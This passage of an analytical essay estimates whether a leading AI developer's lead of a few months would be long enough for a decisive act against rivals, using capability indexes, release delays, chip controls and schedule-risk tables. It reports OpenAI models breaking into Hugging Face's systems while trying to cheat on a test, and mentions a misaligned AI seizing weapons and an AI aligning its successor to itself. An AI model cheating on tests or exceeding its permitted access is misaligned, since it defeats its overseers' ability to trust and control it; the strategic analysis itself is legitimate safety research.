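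Who is ahead also depends on the skill being measured. Lee reports that Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 stayed three points ahead of it in software engineering. The size of a lead depends on the index too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, its index had xAI's Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Epoch's index had them nearly five points apart, a gap of about four months.

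A reasonable estimate of a leading American company's lead is one to five months, with three as the middle value. This estimate is for current abilities, which may be well short of what a decisive act needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the top two models on Epoch's index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

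### Models that developers hold back

All these leads run from one public release to another, but a developer has a model before it releases it. If each developer's delay is the time between having a model and releasing it, then

actual lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay.

GPT-4 had the longest public lead in Epoch's data. No other developer matched its score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 11.6 months later. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus for two months, which is only a guess, the actual lead was

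11.6 + 7 − 2 = 16.6 months.

If two developers wait equally long to release their models, the delays don't change the measured lead. Analysts therefore need to know whether the leader is holding back more than its rivals, which outsiders rarely learn. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of these models was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's released models were then just behind Anthropic's, but it may have been level or ahead once unreleased models are counted.

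Developers also choose release dates for commercial reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and in September Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra. At least one company probably moved a date to keep its competitor from getting all the attention, since both pairs of models are unlikely to have been ready at almost the same time. A public lead of a few days or weeks is therefore almost no evidence of which developer had the ability first.

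### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before anyone with a similar model could attack them. It first released a model of that class for general use on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 uses the same base model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.

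During those nine weeks, public data wrongly showed OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic, because Epoch's data don't include a score for Mythos Preview. On 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's best listed model was 5.8 points behind it, or five months at the trend rate. Anthropic's own version of the index does include Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, about 161. At Anthropic's earlier pace, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

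Anthropic used some internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the scores and concluded that Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Greenblatt disputed whether this analysis was meaningful. But even if Mythos Preview was only level with OpenAI's best model, the public data were wrong by about five months.

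Mythos Preview's lead was larger at exploiting known software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead of the trend.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. The trend predicted Mythos Preview's level of ability for early November and GPT-5.5's for late July, a gap of about three and a half months.

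OpenAI closed it slightly faster than that. According to MindFort's *How good is GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity*, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, initially for partners the government had approved. It released the model on 9 July. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's scores on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test: 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. OpenAI had therefore almost exactly matched Mythos Preview about three months after Anthropic announced it. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%, less than three months after Mythos 5 came out. (By then OpenAI was giving Sol 78.5% on the same test, so a difference of a few points means little.)

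According to Epoch AI, people who thought OpenAI was level with Anthropic from the start were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier checkpoint of Anthropic's model, saved before training had finished. The version Anthropic shared in April was much stronger. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. A developer can therefore gain a lead by continuing to train a model that outsiders think they have already measured.

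The lead also varied by task. Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on a graduate-level science test and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws. Companies reported many more serious flaws in April and May, but they also spent far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anyone planning an act that depended on finding flaws, rather than exploiting them, would have had no good evidence of a lead.

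### What shortens a lead

**Theft** can end a lead fastest. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training, has that model at once, so the lead shrinks to the time since the leader finished it. If a company is six months ahead and someone steals a model it finished a month ago, its lead falls to one month. Unauthorised use is less serious because the owner can cut it off. OraCore mentions reports of such use of Mythos in a private online forum.

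**Training on a rival's outputs**, known as distillation, lets a follower learn from a model whose weights it doesn't have. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody has shown how many months this saved them. Distillation works only on models the follower can query, so restricting access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, probably protects some of the lead.

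**Staff** who move to a rival take what they know with them. Meta rebuilt its AI laboratory in 2025, partly by hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, and its lag then fell from almost 19 months to less than five. Meta also had a lot of money and computing power, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

**Publishing model weights** limits how far behind other developers can be. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the model was 4.4 months behind the frontier and scored higher than anything Google, xAI or Meta had released. Moonshot published its weights, so any developer with enough chips to run it could soon have a model about that close to the leader's. But running a model is much easier than building a better one, and a developer that depended on K3 would still need Moonshot's skills to keep up.

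Open-weight models could matter a good deal for finding software flaws. In April the security expert Alex Stamos predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that they would catch up at this in about six months. In October Epoch's staff still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity as a whole, so his forecast was probably somewhat early.

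### What lengthens a lead

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers had partly avoided the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

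Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new Moonshot model is 4.4 months behind on release, as Kimi K3 was. With six months between releases, its average lag is

4.4 + 6/2 = 7.4 months.

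With a year between releases, it is 10.4 months. The controls would then add three months to the lead over Moonshot, and more if the delayed models were also further behind when released.

Other Chinese companies might be less affected. Gul points out that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The model quickly became one of the three most used on a popular marketplace, although a cheap model can be widely used without being close to the frontier. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each been the first Chinese developer to match an American record, so slowing one of them may not slow China by as much.

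China is also short of computing power at home. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use energy less efficiently. This 14-fold difference can't be converted directly into a lead in months, because a developer can use several sites and rent others. Chinese models were only about six months behind in mid-2026 despite the shortage.

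Chip controls don't hold back a leading US developer's most important rival, which is usually another US developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all buy advanced chips, so the leader can extend its lead over the others only by getting more chips or using them better.

Secrecy also lengthens a lead over domestic rivals, but the case of Anthropic's Mythos suggests that it adds little when it starts late. OpenAI matched the model in about three months, even though most people could not use it. Yudkowsky gives the same figure for a leader that hides its work only at the end. OpenAI had probably started on its own model long before it heard of Mythos. AI that speeds up research lengthens a lead only if the follower cannot speed up in the same way.

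### If the government stopped the other American companies

The US government could lengthen the lead by merging the leading American projects or ordering all but one to stop. The nearest remaining rival would then probably be Chinese, and the lead would be about six months instead of three.

Merging the companies would not by itself put the United States further ahead of China, because the best American model already determines that lead. The merger might extend the lead later if the combined project used its chips and researchers better than the separate companies had. The project might also lose months while formerly rival teams argued over methods and moved onto shared systems.

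This assumes that the government has the legal power to stop the companies and uses it in time. If officials begin only when one company reaches the needed capability and take four months to act, a domestic rival three months behind will already have caught up. The order must also cover work that the public can't see, because a company could stop releasing models but keep developing them. An index of released models would not show this.

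The halted companies would still have their model weights, and their staff would still know how to build more models. The government would have to secure both. If someone stole the weights or a foreign employer hired the staff, another rival could soon be as close as the one the government had stopped. The government would also have to be right that no other country was closer than China. In June 2026, officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that both Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected.

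Finally, a combined American project would keep its full lead over China only if China carried on as before. China would probably notice if the United States merged its AI companies, and might respond by pooling its own developers' chips or stealing the project's work. If that cut the lead from six months to three, the project would have no more time than a single company has now.

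## Comparing the required lead with the leads that exist

An analyst can estimate the required lead by adding up low, middle and high values for each stage. The values here are judgements, in months, and all but one come from the stage estimates. The exception is the time governments would need to negotiate an agreement. The low value is one month, which they might manage in a crisis, and the high value is three years, which is how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took. The middle value of a year is a guess.

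| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 2 | 12 | 96 |
| Verify | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Build, existing factories | 13 | 20 | 60 |
| Build, new industry | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Carry out the act | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| Reach working enforcement | 3 | 12 | 42 |
| Negotiate an agreement | 1 | 12 | 36 |

For an act that the leader carries out itself, building can overlap with alignment and verification, and the rest has to follow in order:

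required lead = longer of (align + verify) and (build), + carry out + enforce.

The leader could instead show governments what its system can do and persuade them to stop everybody, itself included. Nobody would have to trust the system with anything irreversible, so alignment and verification could wait until rivals had stopped. Governments could also prepare inspections openly during the talks. If half the enforcement work happens then,

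required lead = longer of (talks) and (half of enforcement), + half of enforcement.

As before, AI does 70% of alignment and verification work, and 20% of all other work, ten times as fast. The low values stay the same because they already assume a lot of help from AI or an exceptionally fast pace. The times for new industry also stay the same because they assume that robots do nearly all the physical work. Each cell gives the low, middle and high totals in months.

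| Act | One stage at a time | With overlap | With overlap and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to build | 6 / 31 / 168 | 6 / 31 / 168 | 6 / 17 / 84 |
| Existing factories | 19 / 51 / 228 | 16 / 33 / 168 | 16 / 27 / 89 |
| New industry | 26 / 71 / 248 | 23 / 53 / 168 | 23 / 51 / 119 |
| Enforced agreement | 4 / 24 / 78 | 3 / 18 / 57 | 3 / 15 / 47 |

A leading American company is usually one to five months ahead of its nearest American rival and four to eight months ahead of Chinese developers. None of the middle estimates of the total time needed fits within eight months, even with overlapping work and help from AI. Two of the low estimates do fit, one for an agreement and one for an act that requires building nothing.

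### The chance that each act fits

A total of middle estimates is a poor guide to the odds of finishing on time. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, a house-building schedule has only about a 7% chance of meeting its finish date after accounting for uncertain durations.

An analyst can get similar odds for a decisive act by assuming that every stage has the weights used earlier for alignment, which were 30% for the low case, 50% for the middle and 20% for the high. The low value represents the bottom 30% of outcomes, so it goes at the midpoint of that range, the 15th percentile. By the same rule, the middle value goes at the 55th percentile and the high value at the 90th. The analyst can estimate the other percentiles by plotting the logarithm of each duration against the normal z-score of its percentile, then joining the three points with straight lines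 and extending them at both ends.

Alignment and verification share one percentile, as do execution and enforcement. In half the trials, a single random percentile applies to every part of the schedule, including building. In the other half, each part gets its own percentile. This mix makes the correlation between the parts 0.5. The table uses the schedules with overlap and AI.

| Act | 1-month lead | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
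|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to build | under 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% |
| Existing factories | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 35% |
| New industry | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 11% |
| Enforced agreement | 1% | 15% | 30% | 70% |

The percentages are more precise than the inputs justify, so that readers can check the arithmetic. They are also based on the assumptions that every stage eventually works and that deciding whether to go ahead takes no time. If that decision took two months, an eight-month lead would leave six for the work, and the chance for an act that requires building nothing would fall from 17% to 9%.

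The table's figures for the agreement apply only if the other governments accept one. If there is only an even chance of that, the agreement's 30% at eight months falls to 15%, slightly below the figure for the act that requires building nothing.

Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, warns that treating risks as independent greatly understates the total risk. GAO suggests letting one cause of delay affect several tasks, which avoids having to guess a correlation for every pair. The shared percentile is a crude version of this method.

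Correlation between the durations of the parts makes both very short and very long schedules more likely, and a developer with a short lead needs a very short schedule. An act with nothing to build would have a 23% chance of fitting within an eight-month lead if all the parts always ran fast or slow together, and an 11% chance if they were independent. For an act using existing factories and a 24-month lead, the figures are 46% and 25%.

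### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table shows the required lead in months when one input at a time changes from its middle value to its low or high value. In the last row, the speed-up changes from tenfold to infinite and then to twofold.

| Input changed | Nothing to build (17 months) | Existing factories (27 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Align | 15 to 48 | 27 to 48 |
| Verify | 16 to 24 | 27 either way |
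| Build | no effect | 24 to 60 |
| Carry out | 17 to 21 | 26 to 31 |
| Enforce | 10 to 42 | 20 to 52 |
| AI speed-up | 16 to 23 | 26 to 30 |

Faster enforcement saves the most time in both cases, although most of the argument about decisive acts concerns alignment. Slow alignment can add more than two years, but fast alignment saves only about two months when nothing has to be built, because the middle case already includes a large speedup from AI. Fast alignment saves no time when the act has to wait for a factory to be built.

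No single change brings either act within eight months, and making the AI infinitely fast saves less than two months. An act that requires building nothing still takes just over eight months when alignment and enforcement are both set to their low values.

### When a lead of months would be enough

A lead of about eight months would be enough only under several conditions at once, and each has different supporters.

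The act must need no new machines, or the developer must already have them. In *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Larsen list four ways a leader might prevent misaligned superintelligence: sabotage, including attacks through software; sharing a cheap alignment method; outracing everyone; and getting governments to regulate rivals. They do not say how likely sabotage is to work. They hope extending the lead won't require exotic new technology, but they don't rule out needing it.

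Alignment and verification must together take about three months. Greenblatt comes closest to thinking this likely. He describes a few months of human work and perhaps one more month after handing over to the AIs. Anthropic's proposal to catch and correct faults in early AGI also implies a short process, though for systems that may be much weaker. A reader recalls in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that an AI in the scenario *AI 2027* does ten simulated years of alignment work in two real months. But that AI aligns its successor to itself, not to people. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment will take far longer.

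Enforcement must work within about three months. Scher and colleagues set a target close to that, 100 days, for registering smaller clusters. But they assume that the United States and China lead the effort together, so their target is little evidence that a company acting alone could move as fast.

The lead must also last until the act is complete. Bostrom thought a project far enough ahead might be able to protect its lead, but OpenAI took only about three months to match Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws.

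*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* objects to plans that fail if any one condition fails, and counts eight such conditions in Google's 2025 safety plan. The same objection applies here. If the four conditions above were independent and each 60% likely, the chance of all four holding would be only 13%.

### Correcting for optimism

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has run late. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) cites a 1994 study of its causes by Buehler, Griffin and Ross. The usual remedy is to ask how long comparable projects took instead of imagining the steps of the new one.

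Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the results of more than 16,000 large projects, including technology projects, Olympic Games and hydroelectric dams. His co-author Gardner (2023), in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, reports that just under half finished within budget, and only about 8.5% finished both within budget and on time. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, fewer than 1% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 62%. Among IT projects, 18% had overruns above 50%, and those overruns averaged 447%.

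Most of these figures are about cost, which is an unreliable guide to delay. The Manhattan Project spent five and a half times its forecast but finished close to its target date. The best evidence on delays is the Congressional Budget Office's study of American weapons programmes. Programmes with the most overlap ran 49% late on average, and those with the least ran 59% late. A 50% schedule overrun is therefore a reasonable correction to try.

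| Act | Middle required lead | With a 50% overrun | Chance with 8 months | Chance with 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to build | 17 months | 26 months | 17% → 7% | 60% → 45% |
| Existing factories | 27 months | 41 months | under 1% | 35% → 9% |
| New industry | 51 months | 76 months | under 1% | 11% → 3% |
| Enforced agreement | 15 months | 22 months | 30% → 21% | 70% → 52% |

This correction is probably too large for the building stage. The estimates for existing factories already reflect actual programmes, including some that went badly, so adding another 50% partly counts the same delays twice. The correction is more justified for alignment and verification, because those estimates rest on researchers' expectations. Applying the 50% overrun to those two stages alone raises the middle total for an act that requires no building from 17 months to just under 21.

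Flyvbjerg's own method, reference class forecasting, replaces a general correction with one based on similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains how British transport planners use it. In one group of past projects, 80% had cost overruns of no more than 32%, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending adds 32% to the budget. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate in economics, considers using this method the most important advice for making forecasts more accurate.

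Nobody can apply it properly to alignment, because there are no completed projects to compare. If alignment and verification overran their schedules by the same proportion as the worst IT projects overran their budgets, the middle estimate for the two together with AI would rise from nearly seven months to 36. That is close to the high case of 44 months, which is one reason to take the high case seriously.

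Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* suggests where delays might come from. The developer might have to rebuild the system so that people could understand its reasoning, or harden it against outsiders who try to trick or blackmail it. The developer might also discover late that its chosen act was unsafe and have to prepare for a different one. Suppose six possible surprises each have an independent 30% chance of happening, and each would cause a three-month delay. The average total delay would be 5.4 months, about two-thirds of an eight-month lead, and the chance of avoiding all six would be only 12%.

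### Whether the numbers only dress up guesses

Many of the inputs are guesses, and a probability calculated from guesses can be mistaken for a measurement. American intelligence made this mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. That month's estimate, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date, almost a year after the actual test.

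The 1946 forecast was labelled educated guesswork, but later analysts still narrowed the range without good evidence. Three-point estimates have a similar weakness. GAO points out that a pessimistic figure may combine several risks or include a general allowance for the unknown, so nobody can tell afterwards which risk accounts for it.

An analyst should therefore rely only on conclusions that would hold even if the inputs were badly wrong. If every middle duration were half as long, an act using existing factories would still take about 13.5 months and one needing new industry about 25, both too long for an eight-month lead. But an act with nothing to build would take just under nine months and an agreement a little over seven, which are too close to eight to tell whether either would fit.

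Someone who avoids numbers and says only that a lead of a few months might be enough is still making assumptions about alignment, factories and inspections, and other people can't easily check them. The numbers help an analyst find which assumption most affects the estimate, but they are far too weak to justify an irreversible act.

### A leader that misjudges its lead

The CIA's error also led it to overestimate the American lead. In mid-1948 its best estimate implied that the Soviet Union would get the bomb eight years after the United States. The actual lead was 49 months, about half as long.

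Steury explains that the analysts relied heavily on how long the American project had taken, so they made too little allowance for what the Soviet Union learned from spies, published information and captured German scientists, or from knowing that a bomb was possible. They also thought the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium ore. In 1947 they learned that a plant in eastern Germany was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for a Soviet uranium works, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts still trusted their ore estimates. An analyst who judges a rival AI developer mainly by its known supply of chips could make the same mistake.

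Suppose a company believes it is eight months ahead but is really four months ahead. Its planned act requires building nothing, and it expects every stage to match the low estimate. It therefore plans to finish alignment in month 2 and verification in month 3, and to carry out the act a week later. It expects enforcement to work three months after that, in month 6¼, which seems to leave almost two months of its lead unused.

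The rival actually reaches the same capability in month 4, three weeks after the act. If the act missed part of the rival's project, the rival would have more than two months to use what was left before inspectors could reliably stop it. It would also know by then that it was under attack. Without assuming the low values, the chance that the act fits within the lead is 3% instead of the 17% the company expected. If the company gave equal odds to a four-month and an eight-month lead, the chance would be 10%.

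The company could reduce this danger by starting only if it expected to finish within half its estimated lead. It should also estimate the lead again after verification, since that is its last chance to stop before doing anything irreversible. With the low values, though, the half-lead rule requires an estimated lead of at least 12½ months, which is longer than the 11 months that Chinese developers might need to match Claude Fable 5.2.

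Whoever is ahead can also underestimate their lead. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared that Germany was ahead when it was nowhere near building a bomb. An AI developer that made the same mistake might skip months of testing it had time to do.

### What to do about a shortfall

The most direct response is to lengthen the lead. If the government stopped the other leading American companies, the lead might grow from three months to six, which would raise the chance for an act that requires building nothing from under 2% to 9%. Better protection against theft would also help. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky names information security as one of four main ways to reduce the risk and thinks that people worried about AI have neglected it.

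Greenblatt and Larsen propose that AIs help by showing governments the dangers, so that officials become more willing to make sacrifices for delay. They also consider using AI to develop weapons that could extend the lead, but warn that a misaligned AI might take control of those weapons.

Sometimes a leader can gain time for safety without lengthening its lead. If its security is so poor that a foreign rival progresses mainly by stealing its work, slowing down would slow the rival as well. According to the roadmap, this delay has almost no downside. It allows more alignment research before anyone has a dangerous system, but it leaves the rival just as close.

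Preparing earlier has the best arithmetic. If the developer finished all the building and most of the alignment research before day zero, and governments had inspectors ready, the middle required lead with AI would be

2 + 2.2 + 0.8 + 3 = 8 months.

That would fit within the longest recent estimates of the lead over China at the level of current models, but not within the lead over another American company. The introduction to Soares's list argues that a developer probably needs to spend years beforehand steering towards designs that are easier to align. Companies racing one another have little reason to do that. Rivals may also notice the factories and inspectors.

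A smaller act would require less of the AI. For example, a developer could use a closely supervised system to design inspection equipment or look for hidden AI projects, and give the results to governments. Greenblatt and Larsen favour this kind of work partly because people can check much of it, for instance by having one team try to defeat what another has built. Yudkowsky objects that a measure too weak to stop the next developer only postpones the disaster. Better inspection equipment can stop a developer only if governments decide to use it.

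A less forceful act is not always quicker. MIRI's example of fast-running copies of human researchers would not stop anyone, but the roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that copying human brains would take three to five years even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. It calls this almost hopeless for a company that has only its own lead.

The leader could also stop improving its AI, put everything into safety research, and hand the results to whoever overtook it. This would show governments that it took the danger seriously enough to sacrifice its position. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may later look like the obviously right choice, but they doubt that a chief executive would agree to it. The new leader also might not use the research.

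The remaining response is a pivotal process. AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. 80,000 Hours lists this spread of AI among the plan's four principles, as an alternative to one project building an overwhelming lead. Under this plan, no developer would need to complete a decisive act before a rival caught up.

Starting negotiations early would also help. If governments began a year before day zero, an eight-month lead would give them 20 months, and the chance of having working enforcement in time would rise from 30% to 62%. If the chance that every necessary government accepted were only 50%, the combined chance would be 31%, nearly twice the figure for an act that requires building nothing.

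Those odds don't cover how long the agreement would last or whether somebody would evade it. *Additional Research for Plan A* says the plan's creators disagreed about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. They think further research could improve the estimate considerably, and that research, unlike a decisive act, can start now.
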